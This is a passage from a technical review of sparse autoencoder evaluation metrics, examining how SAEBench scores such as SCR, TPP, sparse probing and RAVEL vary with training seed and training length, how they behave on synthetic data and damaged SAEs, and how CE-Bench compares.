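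SCR has the more serious problem, because it falls for both BatchTopK SAEs at every N. At N = 10 and an L0 of 50, it drops by 1.4 × 0.065 ≈ 0.09 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens, about three times the smallest reliable difference in the reseed test. The Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 stays almost level at N = 10, with a slope of +0.005, but both Matryoshka SAEs decline at N = 50 and above. The audit's main text reports that SCR falls for two of the four SAEs at N = 10, which fits these slopes, but its summary table lists a decline for three of four.

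These results seem to conflict with the early checks, in which both scores rose on average during training. But Karvonen and colleagues found that most of the improvement in many scores comes in the first 50 million tokens, before the audit's slopes begin. An SCR score could rise quickly at first and then decline slowly over a longer run. The slopes compare briefly trained SAEs with fully trained ones, because Chanin excluded the untrained snapshots from this analysis. They therefore don't support his claim that the decline at N = 500 implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

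A falling score is also evidence against a metric only if the SAE improves at what the metric measures. More training improves reconstruction, but it could also lead a BatchTopK SAE to split general latents into narrower ones, or lead narrower latents to absorb general ones. Ten latents would then carry less of a concept such as gender, and a lower SCR score would be correct. The Matryoshka score at N = 10 stays nearly level, which fits this explanation because nesting protects general latents. The scores of both Matryoshka SAEs decline at larger N, which fits it less well. Measuring absorption on the same snapshots could help test this explanation, but the audit left that metric out.

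### Telling dissimilar SAEs apart

A score can move in the right direction and still fluctuate too much to be useful. To check for this, Chanin removed the smooth trend from each SAE's score, measured how much the score still jumped between snapshots, and compared those jumps with the spread between the four SAEs' average scores. A ratio of 1 means the spread between SAEs is no larger than the fluctuations of a single SAE.

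| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Mean squared reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes, k from 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, N from 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| SCR, N from 50 to 500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL cause and isolation | 0.7–1.0 |

At commonly used values of N, SCR separates these SAEs better than RAVEL disentanglement or automated interpretability, both of which Chanin recommends reporting by default. For scores with ratios up to 2, including automated interpretability, he describes choosing a winner from one snapshot as roughly a coin flip. TPP again depends on N, separating the SAEs best at 50 and 100, where it falls during training, and poorly at 10, where it rises.

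Reconstruction error separates the SAEs most clearly, but it isn't necessarily the best guide to the quality of their latents. A repeatable measure can still give good scores to SAEs with poor latents, as the example of the infinitely wide SAE with perfect reconstruction showed.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

The four SAEs in that test differ in architecture or L0, but researchers more often have to choose between versions of one method that differ in a single setting. To test this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on 300 million tokens, all with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100. At each training step, the first variant drew one random nested size in addition to the full width, and the others drew two, three and four. Each variant drew sizes uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a size between 64 and 128 was as likely as one between 16,384 and 32,768. Gemma Scope 2 appears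 to use the same kind of sampling.

Chanin trained every variant with three seeds, which shows variation that reseeding an evaluation can't detect, since training runs that differ only in their seed can learn different latents. He cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that such runs share only about 30% of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, in training runs with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder directions from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

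#### Dividing up the variance

With nine snapshots from each of the 12 training runs, every metric has 108 scores. Let $x_{v,s,t}$ be the score of variant $v$ with training seed $s$ at snapshot $t$. The variance has three parts:

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \operatorname*{Var}_v\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\Big), \qquad V_{\text{seed}} = \operatorname*{mean}_v\, \operatorname*{Var}_s\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\Big), \qquad V_{\text{snap}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{v,s}\, \operatorname*{Var}_t\, x_{v,s,t}$$

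The first part is how much the variants' averages differ, which is what a researcher wants to know. The second is how much the result depends on the training seed, and the third is how much it changes between snapshots of one run. Dividing each part by the sum of all three gives its share:

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
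| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared reconstruction error, for reference | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

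Noise alone would make the variants' averages differ a little. In 5,000 simulations with random numbers in place of scores, the variant share exceeded 0.10 about 2% of the time and 0.20 less than 0.1% of the time. Chanin therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric detects the variant. Of 34 scores, counting different values of k and N separately, seven have a variant share above 0.20: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement.

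RAVEL's place on that list is doubtful. The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, but the nine snapshots from one run tend to be high or low together, so a seed that happens to produce a good SAE raises its variant's average. With three seeds per variant, chance alone should produce a variant share of about a third of the seed share. For RAVEL disentanglement, that is 0.26 / 3 ≈ 0.09. The observed share of 0.25 is about three times as large, but a conventional F-test, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, would require a ratio of just over four for significance. For sae-probes the ratio is about ten at k = 1 and eight at k = 5, so its result is much more reliable.

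The rankings from different seeds support this reading. The average correlation between pairs of seeds in how they ranked the four variants was 0.67 for each of the two sae-probes scores, but only 0.20 for RAVEL disentanglement.

The shares can also understate a metric's ability to detect the variant because, as Chanin acknowledges, a steady change in the score during training adds to the snapshot part. TPP at N = 500 has a variant share of only 0.05 because its score trends downward, but its rankings are stable between seeds. The same variant scores best with all three seeds, and the rankings have an average correlation of 0.87.

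#### Winners that change with the seed

For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produces a different best variant. These include SCR and TPP at N = 10, TPP at N = 20 and the standard sparse probing score at k = 1. Someone who trained each variant only once would have reported a winner on these scores that depended on the seed.

This count sounds worse than it is. If every winner were random, about 13 of the 34 scores would have three different winners, since the probability for each score is 24/64, or 38%. A more informative count is the nine scores that have the same winner with all three seeds, where chance would give about two. They include the reconstruction measures, where drawing one nested size wins, and sae-probes at k = 5, where drawing two wins, so the best variant differs even among the most stable measures.

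There is also no independent evidence that the variants' latents differ in quality. The SAEs differ in reconstruction, but their latents may be equally good, in which case a metric of latent quality should give them similar scores. The experiment shows that most of these scores can't guide a choice of this kind, either because they are too noisy or because the choice makes little difference.

### Agreement between metrics

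The metrics agree moderately well when the SAEs are dissimilar and hardly at all when they are similar. Chanin measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation averaged over all pairs of scores was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. He included only scores whose spread between SAEs was at least as large as their fluctuations, which left 30 scores for the first group and 17 for the second.

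With four SAEs, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an SAE's two ranks. Suppose that one metric ranks the SAEs A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, A, C, B. The rank differences are 1, 2, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 14, and the correlation is −0.4. Chanin found this value between sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10 for the Matryoshka variants, and describes it as a stark contradiction. But a single correlation between two rankings of four items is weak evidence, because random rankings often produce one this low.

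Low agreement between different metrics isn't necessarily a fault either. Karvonen and colleagues included eight metrics because they expected an SAE to do well on some and badly on others. Disagreement between settings of the same metric is harder to defend. A researcher who reports SCR at N = 10 usually doesn't intend a claim about ten latents in particular, so a different ranking at N = 100 would undermine the conclusion. Among the Matryoshka variants, the ranking by SCR at N = 100 correlated negatively with the rankings at N = 2, 10 and 500.

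### A different base model

The ranking can also change with the language model. Karvonen and colleagues found similar trends in reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but substantially different patterns on SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption. For example, Matryoshka SAEs lead on SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Their explanation is that the smaller model probably represents concepts such as professions and spelling less well. If so, the test is less informative on Pythia-160M, and the Gemma-2-2B result is more reliable.

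Alternatively, the test may work on both models, and nesting may help only on some models. An earlier result makes this plausible. In the 2024 paper on SCR and TPP, the best ablation on Pythia-70M, an even smaller model, raised a biased probe's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.91 at telling professors from nurses. That model evidently represented gender and profession well enough for the test to work, so a lack of these concepts can't easily explain why the lead is missing on a larger model from the same family. The product categories used in the other half of SCR might still be too hard.

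The size of the activations may matter too. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, a third as many as Gemma-2-2B's, so a 65k SAE has about 85 latents per dimension on Pythia and 28 on Gemma. Bussmann and colleagues partly attribute Matryoshka's weaker results on a chess model at high L0 to that model's small activations. Chance could also explain the difference, since neither paper reports repeated training runs with different seeds.

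Deciding between these explanations would require testing several architectures and training seeds on more than two models, which the audit doesn't do. Its reseed test covers three model families but uses only one SAE each for GPT-2 and Llama, and its other experiments on real models use only Gemma-2-2B.

### Do Matryoshka's published leads exceed the noise?

On Gemma-2-2B, the answer depends on the metric:

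| Metric | Published result for Matryoshka at 65k | Smallest reliable difference, one run each | Does the lead exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK | Not measured | Almost certainly |
| SCR, N = 20 | Lead of 30–40% | 0.031 | Yes |
| TPP, N = 20 | Lead visible in charts | 0.063 | Uncertain |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Lead visible in charts | 0.004 | Probably |
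| Sparse probing, k = 1 | Counted as a win, without figures | 0.035 | Doubtful |

Bussmann and colleagues report a difference of 0.44 in absorption. This difference would fall below the threshold of 3.93 standard deviations only if a single absorption score had a standard deviation of more than 0.11. The noisiest score in the audit, SCR at N = 500 on GPT-2 Small, has a standard deviation of 0.06, so random evaluation choices are very unlikely to explain the lead.

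Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% lead on SCR, which exceeds the threshold even if the percentage is relative. If a competing SAE scored 0.26 at N = 20, as the 65k Gemma Scope SAE did, a 30% relative lead would be about 0.08, more than twice the threshold.

The size of that lead probably depends on how long the SAEs train. In the audit's longer runs with an L0 of 50, the BatchTopK SAE's SCR score at N = 20 fell by 0.065 per billion tokens while the Matryoshka SAE's rose by 0.008. At those rates, training for 1.5 billion tokens instead of SAEBench's 500 million would widen the difference by about 0.07, so a figure such as "30–40%" applies only to one training length.

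The TPP lead needs to be larger in relative terms. With one run of each, a Matryoshka SAE would have to score about 0.11 to convincingly beat the Gemma Scope SAE, which scores 0.045. Bussmann and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as significantly better on TPP, but they give neither the size of the lead nor a statistical test. Karvonen and colleagues rank Matryoshka as the best architecture on sparse probing, but they report that the scores fall within a narrow range, so the lead may well be smaller than the threshold of 0.035.

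These thresholds cover only the evaluation seed, but the training seed also adds variation. Among the four Matryoshka variants that Chanin trained, the training seed accounted for 26% of the variance in RAVEL disentanglement, about as much as the choice of variant did. A small lead on RAVEL could therefore disappear with another training run.

Matryoshka leads at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and each result comes from a separately trained SAE. If seven architectures were equally good and the results independent, one named in advance would have a 1 in 343 chance of coming first at all three values. The SAEs share training data and test texts, so the results aren't fully independent, but a lucky training run is still an unlikely explanation for Matryoshka's lead at all three.

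Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed nested sizes over random ones for the Matryoshka method because the fixed sizes did slightly better, including on SCR and sparse probing, but they don't report repeated training runs for this comparison. In the audit's test of similar variants, the training seed accounted for 68% of the variance in SCR at N = 20 and 71% in sparse probing at k = 1, so small differences on these two scores are weak evidence that fixed sizes are better.

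## Testing the scores where the right answer is known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test SAEs against known features. It generates artificial activations from a fixed list of features. Chanin later used it in his audit to check sparse probing, SCR and TPP against those known features. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because they need real text and a real model.

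### Making artificial activations

The standard dataset has 16,384 features, each a random direction of length one in a space of 768 dimensions. To make an activation, the program decides which features fire, draws a strength $c_i$ for each of them and adds them up:

$$a = \sum_{i} c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. On average, 34 features fire at once. An SAE trains only on $a$, while the evaluation can also use the feature directions and strengths.

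Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added several complications that they expect in language models. Features fire at different rates, from 40% of samples for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. Features are also correlated, because the program draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one for each feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is about 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest.

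A hierarchy links 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, and no two siblings fire together. The features' directions also overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is the overlap that a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

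They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume that SAEs for language models are also too narrow to hold every feature. One SAE trains in 15–20 minutes on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, so repeating an experiment with several seeds takes little compute.

### Matched directions and firing

The first measure of truth is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Despite its name, it is an average of cosine similarities. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages:

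$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L} \max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \left| w_j \cdot d_{\pi(j)} \right|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $w_j$ is the unit-length decoder direction of latent $j$, and $\pi(j)$ is the feature paired with latent $j$. Duplicate latents lower the score because each feature can be in only one pair. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0.2 with feature 2, while latent B has 0.8 and 0.3. Both resemble feature 1, but the best pairing is A with 1 and B with 2, which gives an MCC of (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6.

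The second measure is an F1 score for when the latents fire. For each latent, the evaluation finds the feature closest to the latent's decoder direction and compares when the two fire. If the feature fires on 100 samples, the latent on 120, and both together on 90, then precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and F1 is 0.82. The final score is the average F1 over all latents.

A latent that has the right direction but fires too often raises MCC and lowers F1. SAEs with a high L0 tend to have many such latents.

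### Which SAEs find the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on all three measures. Researchers had seen broadly the same pattern on language models.

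Because the true features are known, it is possible to say why matching pursuit reconstructs so well. The team varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to change how much the same features overlapped. With more overlap, the other architectures explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit explained more even as its MCC and F1 fell. It was reducing the error by exploiting accidental similarities between directions, without finding the features.

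Even the best SAE scored well below what a linear rule can achieve. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a large advantage, because they had labels and the team tuned a threshold for each feature to maximise F1. But their success shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect these features, and the gap between SAEs and probes reproduces what Kantamneni and colleagues found on real models.

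The data may suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. Their nested sets had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the trees had 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren. The sets don't line up exactly with the levels, because the second set would need 640 latents to hold both roots and children. Still, the more general features are also more common in this data, and nested training favours that ordering. The Matryoshka SAEs also had their own version of the auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, which improved their scores, especially at low L0. But they kept their lead when the team used deeper trees with fewer branches, or changed the firing rates or correlations. They lost part of it when the team greatly increased the variation in firing strengths, and the plain L1 SAE then had the best MCC.

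Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings and got a different order. They took each true feature's similarity to its nearest latent and averaged the results:

| Architecture | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka's last place conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, but TopK's first place doesn't, because they didn't test TopK. The measure differs from MCC, and the SAEs probably differed in width too. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, the average similarity couldn't get much above 0.5, so a score of 0.825 implies either many more latents or an average over something other than all the features. Even when researchers know the true features, which architecture is best still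 depends on how they train the SAEs and what they count as finding a feature.

### The audit's 35 SAEs

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering the same five architectures at seven L0 values. He assumed that an SAE of this width learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. The rarer features serve as a negative control, since an SAE shouldn't score well on concepts it has no latents for.

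He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests:

- Sparse probing has 92 tasks. Some ask whether a single feature is firing. Others ask about a combination, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 are both firing, because a concept that people recognise may be a mixture of the model's own features.
- TPP has 60 groups of four sibling features, which take the place of professions.
- SCR has 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees, depending on the seed. One feature plays the part of profession and the other the part of gender.

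The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of truth. For sparse probing, it gives the range over three kinds of task, excluding the negative controls.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Sparse probing, k = 4 | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | 0.49 to 0.87 | −0.22 to 0.51 |
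| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 35 SAEs, a correlation between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance. Sparse probing is clearly related to MCC at every k, but it can't separate good SAEs from better ones once they all have nearly perfect accuracy. At k = 16, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on the tasks with single common features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

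TPP at N = 10 is unrelated to MCC and negatively related to F1. It is also more closely related to MCC on the negative controls (0.42) than on the features the SAEs should have learned. The relation improves at N = 500, but the score at that setting falls as SAEs train on real activations, so no choice of N passes both tests.

SCR's results are not as bad as the audit's advice to avoid it suggests. At N = 10, its correlation with MCC is 0.65, which is within the range for sparse probing at k = 1, and it is also positively related to F1. The correlation with MCC becomes negative at larger N, falling to −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500.

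Chanin's other objection to SCR comes from a perfect SAE that he built by hand. Its decoder directions are the 4,096 most common features and its latents take exactly the true values, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. At N = 10, it scores lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

This is probably because ten latents are too many. In the perfect SAE, a single latent carries the unwanted feature, and a few others carry the more general features above it in its tree. Ablating ten latents therefore also removes some that the probe depends on. In an SAE that spreads the feature over several latents, more of the ten carry it. The same effect could produce the negative correlations at large N, since 500 latents are 12% of the latents in these SAEs but only 0.8% of those in a 65k SAE. The failure still matters because there is no principled way to choose N on a language model.

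### Batch size and other kinds of data

The batch size used to train SCR's biased probe also affects the result. Chanin tried four batch sizes on one set of tasks, using the 35 trained SAEs, the perfect one and three deliberately damaged ones. The correlation with MCC was 0.72 at a batch size of 8, 0.79 at the default of 16, 0.70 at 32 and 0.54 at 64. The default worked best, and a researcher who used 64 to save time would get scores that correlate less with MCC. But which tasks are drawn matters about as much. Over three sets of tasks, the average correlation at the default was 0.64, so the other two sets must have averaged about 0.57.

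He also changed the data itself. For each of three variants, he trained five new SAEs with different L0 values and used one set of tasks. These are the correlations with MCC among trained SAEs only:

| Data | Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | SCR, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (35 SAEs) | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Firing strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 0.00 | 0.30 |
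| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Chanin regards SCR's swing from 0.90 to −0.10 as a serious failure, too large for noise in the tasks to explain. That is hard to establish with only five SAEs, because two random rankings of five items have a correlation of 0.90 or above, or −0.90 or below, about one time in 12. Sparse probing swings just as far, from 0.00 to 1.00. He attributes the 0.00 to MCC not rising or falling steadily with L0 on that dataset, but doesn't ask whether something similar happened to SCR.

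TPP does better on the variants. On features the SAEs should have learned, its correlation with MCC at N = 10 was between 0.65 and 0.77 on all three, compared with 0.18 on the standard data. TPP's failure therefore seems to depend partly on the dataset, although these figures include the perfect and damaged SAEs, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

The result of the negative control for sparse probing also depends on the data. On the standard dataset, with all the SAEs included, probing for single rare features had a correlation of only 0.23 with MCC. The correlation rose to 0.73 when features fired more often and to 0.67 when their strengths varied more. Chanin suggests that a probe can then detect a rare feature through latents for other features that tend to fire with it. A good probing result doesn't guarantee that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

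### Scrambled and random SAEs on Gemma

On real activations, one can instead damage an SAE on purpose and see which scores react. Chanin compared the 16k Gemma Scope SAE with two damaged copies, one with shuffled decoder directions and one with random weights, on six scores. He ran each evaluation three times, some of them on smaller sets of tasks, so these averages are comparable only with one another:

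| Score | Original SAE | Scrambled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

An SAE with a scrambled decoder is useless for editing a model, because changing the latent for French would change something unrelated. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability still score it as highly as the intact SAE, since they use only the encoder. Its SCR and TPP scores fall sharply, and its RAVEL disentanglement score falls from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR and TPP, which the audit advises against using, therefore detect a fault that sae-probes, the score the audit recommends, can't. Two of the audit's appendices also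 group RAVEL's disentanglement score with those that depend only on the encoder, but its fall here shows that it depends on the decoder too.

The audit's recommended scores would still detect a scrambled decoder, because they include measures of reconstruction, and an SAE with a scrambled decoder can't reconstruct anything. RAVEL's collapse may show little more than this failure to reconstruct. RAVEL doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back, and 0.29 is well below the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, so the model probably couldn't answer the questions at all. SCR and TPP do add the error back, so their fall reflects the directions of the ablated latents. That could matter for subtler faults, such as when a specific latent absorbs a general one, because reconstruction can then stay perfect while the meaning of the decoder direction changes. None of Chanin's controls tests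 a fault of this kind.

MCC ignores the encoder, just as sparse probing ignores the decoder. Shuffling the decoder leaves the set of directions unchanged, so MCC stays the same. F1, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it, would fall sharply, because each latent would be compared with the wrong feature. A score passes the audit if it tracks either MCC or F1, so sparse probing can pass by tracking MCC, even though the two depend on different parts of the SAE. This works as long as SAEs with good encoders also have good decoders, as normally trained SAEs usually should.

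The SAE with random weights scores far above guessing on only the two probing tests. It scores 0.694 on automated interpretability, which is about what a judge could score by always answering no.

### Training one half and freezing the other

Korznikov and colleagues used milder controls, in which one half of the SAE stays random and the rest trains as usual. With a frozen decoder, only the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, only the decoder and the latents' thresholds learn. A "soft-frozen" decoder can learn too, but its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

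| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Half of the passages in the test activated the latent, and guessing would score 0.5.

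The paper's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. Its tests cover 30 comparisons across two architectures, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing at k = 1 and in 20 for RAVEL. Some of the ties on RAVEL are also uninformative, because on layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which is roughly what an edit with no effect would get. The results do show that the gaps are often small, even though the SAEs differ so much in what they could learn.

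The results fit Chanin's controls closely. His SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing at k = 5, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.731. Both have random encoders, and sparse probing uses only the encoder. On RAVEL they scored 0.291 and 0.641. This large difference makes sense because only the second has a decoder trained to work with its encoder.

Chanin's controls also change how to interpret the frozen-decoder results. Sparse probing and automated interpretability don't use the decoder, and the encoder in these SAEs could still be trained. A good score on either metric therefore doesn't prove that the metric rewards randomness. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test, and those SAEs did noticeably worse, with only about 30% of their latents scoring above 0.7 on automated interpretability.

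Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have found the model's true features, but its directions could still match them partly. If those features point in arbitrary directions, the chance that a given one lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting points is below $10^{-315}$. A partial match is much easier, because in so many dimensions a random starting point is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its start and still reach 0.6 with the feature. That isn't negligible, since ordinary SAEs averaged between 0.56 and 0.79 on SynthSAEBench.

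A tighter limit required the directions to keep a similarity of 0.95, so they could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell to 0.691 and sparse probing at k = 1 fell to 0.637, but the RAVEL score was still 0.681. A RAVEL score this high evidently doesn't require decoder directions that match individual features, which supports the suspicion that RAVEL's trained mask can make up for poor latents.

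The paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new architecture and reporting the gap for each metric. The three extra SAEs add considerable compute time to every comparison, about 12 hours each on an NVIDIA A100, but they show how much of a score depends on what the SAE learned.

### The assumption of linear features

SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction whose strength can vary, but language models may not represent all features this way. For instance, a model could place the days of the week around a circle, so that no single direction stands for Tuesday. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of overlap or depth of hierarchy to put into the data.

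They answer that the benchmark is a lower bound. SAEs are designed for linear features, so an architecture that fails when all features are linear is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good argument for taking failures on the benchmark seriously. It also means that non-linear features can't be the only reason SAEs disappoint on language models. But it doesn't show that an SAE that succeeds on synthetic data will succeed elsewhere.

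For that, they point to patterns that synthetic and real data share, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well despite poor reconstruction. The agreement is encouraging but partly circular. Matryoshka's lead on language models comes partly from SCR and TPP, two scores that Chanin then rejected using synthetic data. Its lead on absorption doesn't have this problem.

In one case, success on artificial data didn't carry over to a language model. When Korznikov and colleagues made the 3,200 features in their artificial data equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three features. On Gemma, TopK showed no such advantage, and its frozen versions came about as close to the fully trained version as those of other architectures did to theirs. The researchers concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data.

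The lower-bound argument doesn't apply to the scores, because a score can fail on synthetic data for reasons that don't exist in a language model. Ten latents may be too many for one artificial feature and too few for gender, which biographies express through pronouns, names and titles. A score can also pass more easily on synthetic data. Chanin built the probing tasks from the same features that MCC counts, so an SAE that finds those features should do well on both. For a language model, people choose the concepts to probe, and if those concepts don't match the model's own features, sparse probing could be a less accurate measure of how well an SAE recovers them.

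## Other benchmarks: contrastive texts, steering and supervised baselines

Besides using synthetic data and damaged SAEs, researchers can check a benchmark by comparing its rankings with those of a suite that works differently. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) introduces such a suite for interpretability, which compares how latents respond to stories with opposite content. Another suite, AxBench, tests whether SAEs detect concepts and steer a model better than other methods do.

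### CE-Bench's story pairs

Gulko and colleagues began with 117 million entries from Wikidata, a public database, and filtered out obscure and abstract ones, leaving about 16,000. From these they drew 1,000 subjects, checked them by hand and had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of stories about each. The first story in a pair shows the subject in an extreme form, and the second shows its opposite. For "computer", one story is about the Apex Computer, which maps the world's weather, and the other is about the Null Device, which can't add two numbers.

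The evaluation averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It then computes two numbers for each latent:

$$C = |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad D = |(V_1 + V_2) - \overline{(V_1 + V_2)}|$$

The bar stands for the average over all 5,000 pairs. $C$ is meant to find latents for what differs between the stories, and $D$ to find latents for the subject they share. Three invented latents show how this works:

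| Latent fires on | Story 1 | Story 2 | $C$ | Average sum over all pairs | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast machines | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Computing in general | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Neglected objects | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The evaluation rescales $C$ and $D$ and keeps only the largest value of each, here 1.9 and 4.1 before rescaling. The final score is

$$\text{score} = \max C + \max D - 0.25\,S$$

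where $S$ is a penalty for SAEs that aren't sparse enough.

The method doesn't use a language model as a judge, so the same SAE always gets the same score. But a single latent determines each maximum, and nobody checks what that latent represents. The paired stories also differ in mood, so a latent for gloomy text could produce the largest $C$ for many subjects. A wider SAE has more latents that might produce a high maximum by chance, which could partly explain why scores rise with width.

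Gulko and colleagues used the score to compare 36 existing SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65k latents. TopK and p-annealing SAEs scored higher than ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. The comparison left out Matryoshka SAEs because the team had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them, so it doesn't test SAEBench's main result. Among Gemma Scope SAEs, those for layers 10 and 15 scored higher than those for earlier or later layers.

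### Agreement with a noisy reference

To validate CE-Bench, the team compared its scores with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores for 48 SAEs:

| Formula | Pairs of SAEs in the same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $\max C + \max D$ | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| $\max C + \max D - S$ | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| $\max C + \max D - 0.25\,S$ | 77.3% | 0.71 |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the same order. The 48 SAEs form 1,128 pairs, so the two suites disagree on about 256 of them. Agreement would probably be lower on new SAEs, because the team chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement on these 48.

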